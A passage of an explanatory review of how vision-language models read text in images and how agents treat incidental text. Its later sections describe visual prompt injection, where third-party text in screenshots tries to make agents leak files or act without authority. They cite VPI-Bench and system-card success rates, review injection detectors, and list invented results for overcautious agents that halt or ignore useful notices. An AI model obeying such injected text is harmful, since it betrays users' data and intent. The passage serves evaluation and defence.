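Li and colleagues also compared Qwen3-VL-8B with Qwen3-8B, the text-only model it came from. Of the 58 top heads for typed retrieval, 46 were the same in both models, so most of these heads already handled typed retrieval before the model learned to process images. If the model also uses them to read text in images, it is reusing parts of the text-only model, as Huangfu and colleagues argue.

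### An experiment that could settle the dispute

None of the three studies ablated the OCR heads that aren't retrieval heads as a group of their own. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* does this for a related question about retrieving information from images. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) ranks heads by how well they point at the right evidence and, separately, by how much they help to write it into the output. It then splits the top 100 of each ranking into a shared group, a pointer-only group and a writer-only group, ablates 5 to 30 heads from one group at a time, and compares the result with random heads. The same design would work here:

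1. Use the same passages, typed and as images, with one task that requires finding a number and one that requires copying everything. Include a small and a large model from one family.
2. Score all heads by the strict rule, in which only the character being written counts, for typed text as well as images.
3. Divide the highest-scoring heads into shared, OCR-only and retrieval-only groups.
4. Ablate the same number of heads from each group, in several steps, with random heads from the same layers as a control. Measure typed copying and reading after each step.

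The two theories predict different results:

| Group ablated | If reading has its own heads | If reading reuses the copying heads |
|---|---|---|
| OCR-only | Reading fails, typed copying survives | Little change in either |
| Retrieval-only | Typed copying fails, reading survives | Little change in either |
| Shared | Smaller losses in both | Both fail |

It seems quite likely that the shared heads matter most but that the OCR-only heads also matter for small or unusual print. The step-by-step ablation is important because heads can replace one another. In Qwen3-VL-2B, removing 10 OCR heads raised the edit distance on plain text from 0.012 to 0.028, but removing 20 raised it to 0.409. A tester who had stopped at 10 would have concluded that the heads hardly mattered.

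The random control heads also have to come from the same layers as the OCR heads. On tables, removing 20 OCR heads from Qwen3-VL-2B before its extra training lowered the score by 0.280. Removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by an average of 0.227 in one set of controls and 0.283 in another, so the 0.280 drop is almost no evidence of an effect specific to the OCR heads. After the extra training, the difference was clear. Removing the OCR heads lowered the score by 0.436, while removing random heads lowered it by about 0.05.

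### Text that takes another route

The OCR score measures how much the token being written attends to the image, so it misses text that reaches the output indirectly. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, tested an indirect route with InternVL2-76B and the prompt "describe the image". They blocked all attention from the description to the visual tokens, so image information could reach the description only through the prompt, which comes after the image and can collect information from it. The model still named many of the right objects, and its description scored 0.4 out of 1 for agreement with its normal one. When they blocked the prompt's access to the image and left the direct route open, the score was 0.

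Fine details came directly from the image, presumably including exact spelling. But the gist of a sign could reach the answer indirectly, through the prompt, in which case no head would need to put its largest attention weight on the letters as the model writes. This could matter for the lettered van, where the model's answer contains a colour but none of the company's name.

Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, also found that heads chosen by attention account for only part of reading. They took photographs containing text and used software to paint over the text in a copy of each. They subtracted the model's internal vectors for the copy from those for the original to find what changes when text is present. They found the few directions that capture most of this change and removed them from the vectors while the model ran.

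In Qwen3-VL-4B, ablating the 93 heads whose attention most favoured text over background lowered reading accuracy by 8.2 points, compared with 2.1 for random heads. Removing the text directions lowered it by as much as 69.6 points. The second method is more drastic because it changes every position in the sequence, which also blocks indirect routes. Still, the small loss from ablating the 93 heads suggests that attention to the letters is a poor guide to which heads the model needs.

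### Pointing the reading heads at a bird's wing

One can also choose heads by their outputs, as Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) did in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*. They used the logit lens, a way to read a model's internal vectors as words.

In its last step, a language model multiplies its final vector by a large matrix that has one row for each token in its vocabulary. This gives the logits, which the model turns into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same step to a vector from somewhere earlier in the model:

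logit lens(a) = softmax(W · norm(a))

Here *a* is the vector, norm rescales it as the model normally would, W is the vocabulary matrix, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If "bike" gets a high probability, the vector already points towards the model writing "bike".

Feucht and colleagues put single English words on photographs, asked models to transcribe them, and applied the logit lens to each head's output just before the model wrote the word. They scored each head by the average probability its output gave to the correct word. Ablating the top 10% of heads destroyed the ability to transcribe the words in all four models, while ablating the same number of random heads from late layers did less harm.

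These may not be the heads that Baek and colleagues found. Nearly all of them are in late layers, while several of the heads that responded to particular characters in Qwen2-VL-7B are in the first few layers. In *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, only 35 to 47 of the top 100 pointing heads were also among the top 100 writing heads. A study that uses the term "OCR heads" should therefore state which score it used.

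Feucht and colleagues next chose an image patch and forced the top heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to it. For a patch with the word "bike", the model wrote "bike". For part of a bird's wing with no writing on it, the model wrote "feathers", and for a patch with a branch it wrote "branch". The prompt can also change where the heads attend, without any forcing. In a cartoon frame with a subtitle, two of the top heads in Qwen3-VL-2B attended to the subtitle when the model was asked for a transcript and to the mouse when it was asked for the animal.

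So these heads, which Feucht and colleagues call verbalization heads, seem to turn whatever is in a patch into a word, and reading is one use of that ability. This is a third position in the dispute over whether models have a separate reading circuit, since the heads would be specific neither to reading nor to copying text.

To test whether the shared heads they had found are simply important for vision in general, Huangfu and colleagues ablated them and asked Qwen2-VL-2B whether certain objects were present in photographs. Accuracy fell by at most 0.56 points, not significantly more than with random heads. But those were yes-or-no questions. When Feucht and colleagues ablated the heads they had found in Qwen3-VL-2B, performance on yes-or-no and number questions was also unaffected, but performance on questions that needed some other word as an answer fell slightly more than with random heads.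 Asking "What is this object?" would therefore be a fairer test of the heads that Huangfu and colleagues found.

In the transcription task, Qwen3-VL-8B read 93% of the words on photographs but only 5% of those on a plain white background, although other studies show that the Qwen3-VL models read ordinary pages well. The large letters or the way the prompt began the answer may have caused the low score. Repeating the task with normal pages would show whether the same heads rank highest.

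### The verbalization lens

Forcing heads to attend to one patch at a time is slow, because the model has to run again for every patch. Feucht and colleagues combined the heads into one matrix instead. Each head has a matrix V that extracts a value from a position and a matrix O that converts it into the head's output. Multiplying the two gives the head's effect on any vector it attends to, and adding up the products for the top 10% of heads gives

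L = Σ OV

The verbalization lens multiplies a vector by L and then applies the logit lens. The result is roughly what the model would write if all of these heads attended to that one vector, except that the lens ignores the order of the layers.

The verbalization lens works much earlier in the model than the plain logit lens. Applied to visual tokens before the language model's first layer, it gives "pathway" for a patch of a sign that reads "PATHWAY" and "cloud" for a patch of sky, while the plain logit lens gives mostly noise. A different lens might therefore have found the words from the start in Shi's study, which found that Qwen3-VL-8B takes most of its answer from the image before the vectors resemble words.

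The edits are evidence that the model uses what the lens finds. To replace an ant with an iPod, Feucht and colleagues worked backwards through L to get one vector for "ant" and one for "iPod". At each visual token, they measured how much of the "ant" vector was present, removed it, and added the "iPod" vector in proportion, usually several times as strongly. Patches without any ant in them barely changed. Qwen3-VL-2B then described an iPod resting on a green plant stem, with a glossy, reddish-brown finish that must have come from the ant. In another image, Qwen3-VL-8B described a tractor as a revolver modified to look like a car, because the wheels, number plate and driver were still there.

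On 256 random images, these edits changed the models' descriptions more effectively than edits that used the vocabulary vectors directly, but they were less exact than the best examples suggest. The new object usually had to be given several times the strength of the old one, and the strongest setting also changed unrelated parts of the description.

The lens is good at detecting whether an object is somewhere in an image but only slightly better than other methods at locating it. The table compares the patches the lens picked out with the patches that contained the object. The first score is the overlap between the two sets (shared area divided by combined area), and the second is average precision. A perfect score is 1 for both.

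| Method | Overlap, Qwen3-VL-8B | Overlap, Qwen3-VL-2B | Precision, Qwen3-VL-8B | Precision, Qwen3-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalization lens | 0.190 | 0.249 | 0.407 | 0.463 |
| Logit lens | 0.161 | 0.223 | 0.374 | 0.462 |
| Same method with random heads | 0.167 | 0.157 | 0.302 | 0.224 |

One reason may be that the encoder stores general information about an image in patches unrelated to that information. For example, the lens sometimes gives "outdoors" for a patch of empty background. A word that the lens finds in one patch may therefore describe something elsewhere in the image.

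### Could the lens reveal text that a model read but didn't mention?

The lens could probably show that the text is encoded. It found the word "Pathway" before the language model had processed the image, which is encouraging. But Feucht and colleagues give only examples for written words. Their measurements are for objects, so nobody knows how often the lens finds a word in a photograph, how small the letters can be, or how often it gives a word that isn't there. They also didn't test any text that a model had left out of its answer.

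Even a reliable lens wouldn't show that the text affected the answer. When the image comes before the question, the visual tokens are the same in every layer, whatever the question. The lens would show the same words for the van whether the user asked for the company or the colour.

The lens also gives the same output for a word and for a picture of the thing it names. If it gives "red" for the side of the van, the source could be the lettering or the paint. An OCR program can show which patches contain letters, but the weak localisation scores are a reason for caution. Longer names are also a difficulty, because Feucht and colleagues used only words that are a single token in the model's vocabulary, and "Redline" may be two or more.

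Steinberg and Gal come closer to testing whether unmentioned text matters. They removed the text directions from Qwen3-VL-4B and asked it to count objects, which doesn't normally require reading. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 95.7% in the setting they recommend and to 98.3% in the best one. They suggest that information about text had been interfering with the counting. However, 98.3% was the best result among 12 settings, two of which made counting slightly worse, and in InternVL3.5-4B accuracy fell from 78.9% to 69.2%. They also didn't check whether counting improved only on images that contain text, as it should if text was the cause.

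A more direct test would combine the lens with the edits. A researcher could show the model a photograph of a computer monitor with "camera" written across it and ask which object is present. They would use the lens to check that "camera" appears in the patches with the letters, remove the "camera" vector from only those patches, and ask again. If the model had answered "camera" and now answers "computer monitor", the written word caused the mistake. As controls, they could remove an unrelated word's vector from the same patches, and remove the "camera" vector from the same number of patches elsewhere. The test requires access to the model's weights, so it works only for open models such as Qwen3-VL.

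## Testing what an agent does with text it comes across

An agent that books a train, fills in a form or fetches something from a shelf comes across far more text than its user mentions, and much of it is useful. The agent can learn from an error message why a form won't submit, from a price which of two products fits the budget, and from a sign that a door is locked. So it can't ignore all incidental text. It needs the selective text use that RIO-Bench tests with single questions, but an agent's mistake can send a payment or delete a file.

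### Information and instructions

Suppose an agent reads customer reviews to help its user choose a hotel. One review mentions that the pool closes in October, which is information about the hotel. Another contains an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger, which the reviewer has no authority to give. This instruction is an example of visual prompt injection, which is text in an image or on a screen that a third party wrote to instruct the model.

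Whether text is phrased as a command doesn't determine whether an agent should act on it. "Enter dates as day/month/year" is a command, but it tells the agent what a form accepts, and following it helps the user. A false price contains no command, yet it can lead the agent to the wrong product. A more useful test is whether the resulting action belongs to the task the user set. The agent can use text on a page to decide how to carry out that task, but it shouldn't take on a new task from the text's writer.

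The model gets little help in telling them apart. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WAInjectBench*, write an agent's next action as

aₜ = f(oₜ, pᵤ, pₛ, Hₜ)

where oₜ is what the agent observes at step t, pᵤ is the user's request, pₛ is the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and Hₜ is the list of earlier actions, which some agents also receive. Both reviews enter through oₜ. In a screenshot, both become visual tokens, and no token has a label for who wrote the letters. The website's software may know which words came from the hotel and which from a visitor, but the screenshot preserves only their appearance, which a third party can imitate.

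A developer can train a model to give everything in a screenshot less authority than the user's request. This determines who may set a task, but not which text the model should believe, because the same screenshot can contain both useful and hostile notices.

### A test with three conditions

A fair test has to reward an agent for using helpful text and for resisting hostile text. One way to do this is to build each task in three versions. Suppose the user asks an agent to submit an expense claim for an £84 taxi ride.

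1. **Clean task.** The form takes amounts in pounds. The agent should enter 84 and submit the form.
2. **Task with a notice.** A line on the form, which the user didn't mention, states that the company now takes claims in euros at a rate of 1.15. The agent should enter 96.60.
3. **Task with a third party's instruction.** The form is the same as in the clean task, but the page also contains text from an outsider that tries to make the agent do something else. The agent should enter 84, submit the form and do nothing that the outsider asked.

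The table gives invented results for four agents on 100 such tasks, each in all three versions.

| Agent | Clean task completed | Task with notice completed | Followed the outsider | Completed only the user's task despite the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows any text | 94 | 88 | 41 | 55 |
| Disregards all text the user didn't mention | 94 | 0 | 0 | 94 |
| Stops at anything that looks like an instruction | 92 | 12 | 0 | 9 |
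| Uses text that serves the task | 93 | 86 | 2 | 91 |

A tester who only counted how often an agent followed the outsider would choose the second or third agent, since neither ever did. The third agent is safe mainly because it stops working. The second also does best in the last column, so it would come out ahead even in a test that checks whether the user's task gets done under attack. But it enters 84 in a field for euros every time, so the company underpays the user.

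A tester who needs a single number can count a task as passed only when the agent handles all three versions correctly. By that rule, the four agents can pass at most 55, 0, 9 and 86 tasks.

The second condition also needs a control, because an agent that obeys every notice would do well on it. Some forms should have a notice that doesn't apply, such as one about claims from another country. If the agent converts the amount on those forms too, it is using the text without checking whether it is relevant.

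An agent may also fail the test with the notice because the model didn't read the text correctly. The service may have shrunk the screenshot until the line was illegible, or the model may have silently corrected an unusual word. To check, the tester can give the model the same screenshot at the same size in a separate run and ask for a transcript. If the transcript contains the notice and the agent still entered 84, the model could read the text but didn't act on it.

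A result of 0 failures in 100 tasks is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. If an agent followed outsiders' instructions 3% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 independent tasks would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%.

### VPI-Bench, an early test of the third condition

*VPI-BENCH* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, June 2025) introduced 306 test cases and later added results for GPT-5. The cases use imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. Each combines an ordinary request, such as summarising the day's news, with visible text in which a third party tries to get the agent to carry out a harmful task. In 20.6% of the cases the harmful task is to leak private information, in 24.5% to do something unauthorised, such as changing a file, and in the rest to do both. The agents worked in test environments with mock files and accounts, so they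 could do no real damage.

Cao and colleagues recorded how often an agent attempted the harmful task and how often it succeeded. Three language models read the log of each run and voted on both. On a sample that people had labelled, the vote matched their labels 98% of the time for attempts and 95% for successes.

They tested computer-use agents, which control a whole computer, including its files and command line, and browser-use agents, which work only inside a web browser. The table gives the attacks' success rates, in per cent, for five of the eight agents.

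| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer use | 4.4 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 51.3 | 44.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use | 31.7 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 46.2 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser use | 100.0 | 98.3 | 96.5 | 16.7 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, browser use | 96.5 | 84.2 | 84.2 | 73.3 | 46.7 |
| GPT-5, browser use | 96.5 | 84.2 | 96.5 | 76.7 | 50.0 |

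The study's summary gives success rates of up to 51% for computer-use agents and 100% for browser-use agents. Each is the highest rate for any agent of its type on any platform, and each comes from a small group of cases. Judging by the percentages and the number of cases per platform, the 51% is 20 successes in 39 runs (13 Messenger cases, three runs each), and the 100% comes from 19 Amazon cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind the 51% rate, never completed a harmful task on the BBC pages.

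Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran in both frameworks. On Amazon, attacks succeeded 31.7% of the time when it controlled a computer and every time when it controlled a browser. Cao and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the extra defences in Anthropic's computer-use framework. These may have helped, but on Messenger attacks succeeded more often with computer use (46.2%) than with the browser (16.7%). The two frameworks also had different test cases, and the browser agents could read the third party's text in the page's code as well as on the screen, so their results aren't purely about text in images.

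The user's request made a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the harmful task in 96.67% of the email cases when the user had asked it to reply to emails, but in 16.67% when asked for a summary. The average, 56.7%, is far from both rates. Cao and colleagues suggest that a harmful instruction seems more plausible to an agent when it resembles the user's task. An agent that is replying to emails is also already sending messages, so it needs fewer further steps to carry out the instruction.

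A weak agent can look safe if judged only by the success rate. UI-TARS, an open model trained to operate computers, was susceptible to the attacks but not capable enough to finish the harmful tasks. The attempted rate shows this problem, and the clean condition of the expense test would too, because an agent that can't finish a harmful task may not finish a useful one either.

Adding a warning to the system prompt lowered the rates for some combinations of agent and platform and raised them for others. VPI-Bench has no equivalent of the task with a useful notice, so it couldn't show whether the warning also made agents ignore text they needed.

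All of these models are now old. The results are good evidence that agents in 2025 often followed text that had no authority over them, but they provide little evidence of how often today's agents do so.

### What developers report for newer models

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, has separate results for coding, computer use and browser use. The attacker could refine the attack after seeing how the model responded, or had trained against earlier models. It made 200 attempts per scenario in coding and computer use, and 10 per scenario in browser use. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All figures are for models that reason before they act.

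| Test | How the hostile text reaches the model | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Typed text | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Computer use | Graphical interface | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browser use | Screenshots or the page's text | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

The computer-use figures come closest to measuring how models respond to text in images. The browser figures mix screenshots with typed text, and the coding figures don't involve images. None of the three tests presents the same instruction both as typed text and as an image, so we can't tell from them whether a model resists one better than the other. The modality gap doesn't give a clear prediction. A model that is worse at using text in images might also follow hostile text in images less often, but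 training against typed attacks might not fully carry over to screenshots.

Opus 5's rate of 0.54% in computer use corresponds to about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts. All of them occurred in one of the 14 scenarios, where the attack worked about 7.5% of the time. An average over scenarios can hide a weakness like this, and it is hard to tell from so few scenarios how common such weaknesses are.

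The safeguards in the last column work outside the model. In all three tests, software called a probe inspects incoming content and flags text that looks like an injected instruction. In the browser test, a second program also blocks actions that seem dangerous. The Decoder reported the browser result of 0 out of 129 under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, by the same calculation as before. Real attackers aren't limited to a fixed set of scenarios, though they usually get fewer attempts and know less about their target. Schneier (2026) is more cautious in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, arguing that prevention is impossible in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

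Comparing figures from different system cards is risky, even for the same developer. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 never succeeded in a coding environment. The July card gives a success rate of 7.03% for the newer Opus 4.8, and 17.44% without reasoning. Opus 4.8 may have been easier to attack, but the attacks or scenarios may also have become harder to resist. In a graphical interface, attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases after 200 attempts. That matches 11 out of 14, so the test probably had 14 scenarios, like the later one, in which attacks succeeded in seven scenarios for Opus 4.8 and one for Opus 5.

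Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, so the July figures don't describe its newest models. A model's resistance to attacks can also vary by setting. When Claude Mythos 5 ran with reasoning and without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 0.82% of attempts in computer use and 29.7% in the browser.

### Can one compare developers?

The same card includes a benchmark for comparing different companies' models. The security firm Gray Swan built it with the British and American government institutes for AI safety and several model developers. People searched for attacks that worked against leading models in 28 scenarios covering coding, computer use and other tools, and the organisers kept 1,130 attacks that tended to work on several models. The results don't separate attacks in screenshots from attacks in typed text.

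| Model | Attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards, while the other companies' public services may have included some, so those safeguards can't explain Claude's advantage. But the comparison comes from Anthropic's own report and depends on one collection of attacks.

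The risk of a successful attack depends heavily on the number of attempts, and a tester can't work out the risk from many attempts by measuring only one. A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed with probability 1 − 0.969¹⁵, or 38%, but the measured figure is 20%. Some scenarios are probably much easier to attack than others, so repeated attempts often fail in the same scenarios.

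OpenAI's own tests rank its three models in the opposite order from Gray Swan's, with Luna the most resistant instead of the least. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, from an August 2026 update to the system card. Indirect attacks reach the model through content such as emails, web pages, files or tool output, and the averages don't separate out screenshots. OpenAI may have changed the models between the tests, but differences in the attacks could also reverse a ranking when the gaps are this small.

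Google has published less data to compare. VentureBeat reports that the system card for Gemini 3 contains no absolute success rates. Gray Swan's benchmark included Gemini 3.1 Pro, but people had used that model to find the attacks, so its score isn't comparable with the others.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The same caution applies here. The Opus 5 results on prompt injection also cover only the third condition. Anthropic gives no matching figures for how often the model disregarded useful notices or the safeguards blocked harmless actions. The safeguards may cause few of these errors, but attack success rates don't measure them.

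### Detectors and false alarms

A detector checks content before the agent acts on it and flags anything that seems to contain an injection. Developers can add one to an agent without retraining the model. A detector's usefulness depends on the share of attacks it catches and the share of harmless inputs it flags.

Liu and colleagues tested five image detectors on 2,022 images with attacks and 948 without. Some of the attacks visibly change the page, for example by adding text. Others change pixels in ways people can't see and contain no written words. The table pools the results for each kind of attack and includes three of the detectors and two ways of combining all five.

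| Detector | Visible attacks caught | Invisible attacks caught | False alarms on screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked whether the image is malicious | 81% | 1% | 0.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, trained as a detector | 36% | 8% | 12.0% |
| JailGuard | 6% | 7% | 5.0% |
| Alarm if any of the five raises one | 87% | 17% | 16.8% |
| Alarm only if most of the five do | 3% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o detected only 38% of attacks on average, mostly because more than half of the images contain invisible attacks. It caught about four in five attacks that used written text and rarely raised a false alarm. Adding the other four detectors caught a few more visible attacks but raised false alarms on one in six harmless screenshots.

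Text detectors examine the page's text instead of the picture. The best, PromptArmor, caught 28% of the hostile passages and falsely flagged 0.1% of harmless ones. Many of the passages it missed contained no explicit instruction. When Liu and colleagues rewrote one group of attacks by hand to make them less conspicuous, PromptArmor's detection rate on that group fell from 70% to 36%. The lower rate is more realistic for an attacker who knows about the detector.

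False alarms also add up across a page and over a task. Pages with comments had 6.7 separate passages on average. If all the text detectors together flag 2.48% of harmless passages, and the errors are independent, they flag 1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.7, or about 15.5%, of harmless pages. An agent that takes 30 screenshots per task would have at least one false alarm in about 8% of tasks at GPT-4o's rate of 0.28%, and in 99% of tasks at a rate of 14%. Screenshots from one task resemble one another, so errors probably cluster and the real shares would be lower, but a detector that stops the agent on one in seven harmless screens is clearly unusable.

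The 14% comes from a faster detector. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, combined two checks that don't require a large model:

1. Software measures how sharply brightness changes at each pixel, then calculates the variance of these values over the screenshot. A low variance means that the page has unusually little visual variety, which Du and colleagues found to be more common in their attack images.
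2. An OCR program reads the screenshot twice, once with very bright areas inverted to bring out faint text. The software then searches the result for phrases that ask for an action.

SnapGuard took 1.81 seconds per image, compared with 14.50 for GPT-4o. It caught an average of 66% of attacks over eight groups, with false alarms on 4% of separate images and 14% of screenshots. GPT-4o caught 55% with no false alarms. (Du and colleagues report quite different scores from Liu and colleagues for some of the other detectors, so one shouldn't combine the two sets of results.)

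SnapGuard's average is higher than GPT-4o's because of attacks without written words. On the five groups of attacks with visible text, GPT-4o caught 80% to 93% and SnapGuard caught 70% to 82%. Against written instructions, SnapGuard's advantage is therefore its speed.

Both of SnapGuard's checks could also flag text the agent needs, since an error page is often a short request for action on a plain background. Neither study reports false alarms separately for pages with warnings, error messages or instructions that serve the user's task. To measure this, a tester could run the second condition of the expense test with and without the detector and count how many tasks with a useful notice the agent completes each time.

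The effect of a false alarm depends on how the software responds. If it stops the task, every false alarm leaves the user's task unfinished. If it asks the user to confirm one action, the disruption is smaller, but a user who sees many such questions may start approving them without reading. Cao and colleagues suggest that an operating system could distinguish an agent's actions from a person's and require extra confirmation for deleting files or changing system settings. Such a limit doesn't depend on recognising hostile text, and the agent can still read every notice.

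### Reading labels in a simulated shop

Text is harder for a robot to read than for an agent on a computer, because labels curve around bottles, signs are far away, and the relevant side of a package may face the shelf. *Sari Sandbox* (Gajo, Merales and colleagues, 2025) simulates a convenience store where this kind of reading can be tested. The store has three layouts and 250 products based on real packaging, with prices, ingredients and nutrition facts. Each product also has a random expiry date that appears only when someone picks the product up, so an agent has to act before it can read the date.

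The labels are legible, at least to OCR software. PaddleOCR read product labels with a character error rate of 1.4%, though it had trouble with rotated text and decorative lettering.

Gajo and colleagues gave tasks to people in virtual reality and to an agent that used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent attempted only the easy tasks, such as finding a box of cereal and picking it up.

| Store layout | People, completed | Agent, completed | People, average time | Agent, average time |
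|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.9% | 68.6% | 47 s | 780 s |
| 2 | 100% | 45.1% | 73 s | 660 s |
| 3 | 93.3% | 33.3% | 61 s | 420 s |

The agent failed a task if it took more than 45 minutes or got lost. The scores depend on navigation and grasping as well as reading, so they can't show how many failures were due to misread labels. The hardest tasks depend more on reading, for example finding out which of two biscuits contains less sugar and scanning that one at the checkout. People completed all of these tasks, but the agent didn't try them. Gajo and colleagues present the agent's results as proof that the environment works, not as a measure of what the best agent could do.

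The shop would suit a test with three conditions, because the software has the text of every label and can score the result automatically. In each condition, the user asks for a carton of milk. In the clean condition, every carton is fresh. In the second, the nearest carton is past its expiry date, and the agent should put it back and take another even though the user didn't mention expiry dates. In the third, an outsider has written text telling the agent to run a different errand. To test reading separately from movement, the tester can also hand the agent the right carton, already turned towards the camera, and ask whether it is suitable.

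### Signs that do have authority

The rule that only the user can set tasks works fairly well on a computer, but it isn't enough in a street or a building. A self-driving car should obey a "Road closed" sign, even though the sign is text from a third party and the passenger never mentioned it. A delivery robot should also obey a "Staff only" sign on a door.

Most such signs restrict how an agent may carry out its task and don't give it a new one. This suggests that physical agents should follow a different rule and accept restrictions more readily than new tasks. Under that rule, anyone could stop a robot by printing a false sign. But obeying a false sign can do less harm than ignoring a real one. A delivery robot that obeys a false "Staff only" sign arrives late, while a car that ignores a real "Road closed" sign may drive into a trench. A test should therefore include both genuine and false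 signs and report the two kinds of error separately. It should also include other evidence, such as barriers or a map, that would help a careful person tell genuine signs from false ones.

Text can mislead a robot without instructing it. If a typographic attack makes a robot fetch the wrong jar, a detector that looks for instructions will miss the attack because the text contains none. The tester needs the same controls as for the lettered van, which here are the same jar with no text and the same jar with a neutral word on it.

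A robot's camera also has a limit on how small legible text can be, but the robot can move closer. Suppose the camera needs letters 20 pixels high, roughly where accuracy began to fall in the phone videos described earlier, and the letters on a door sign are 10 pixels high from four metres away. Their height in the image is roughly inversely proportional to distance, so the robot has to move to within about two metres. A tester should record how far away the robot was when it made its decision and whether it moved closer first, because opening the door from four metres away without having read the sign is a different mistake from reading the sign and going in anyway.
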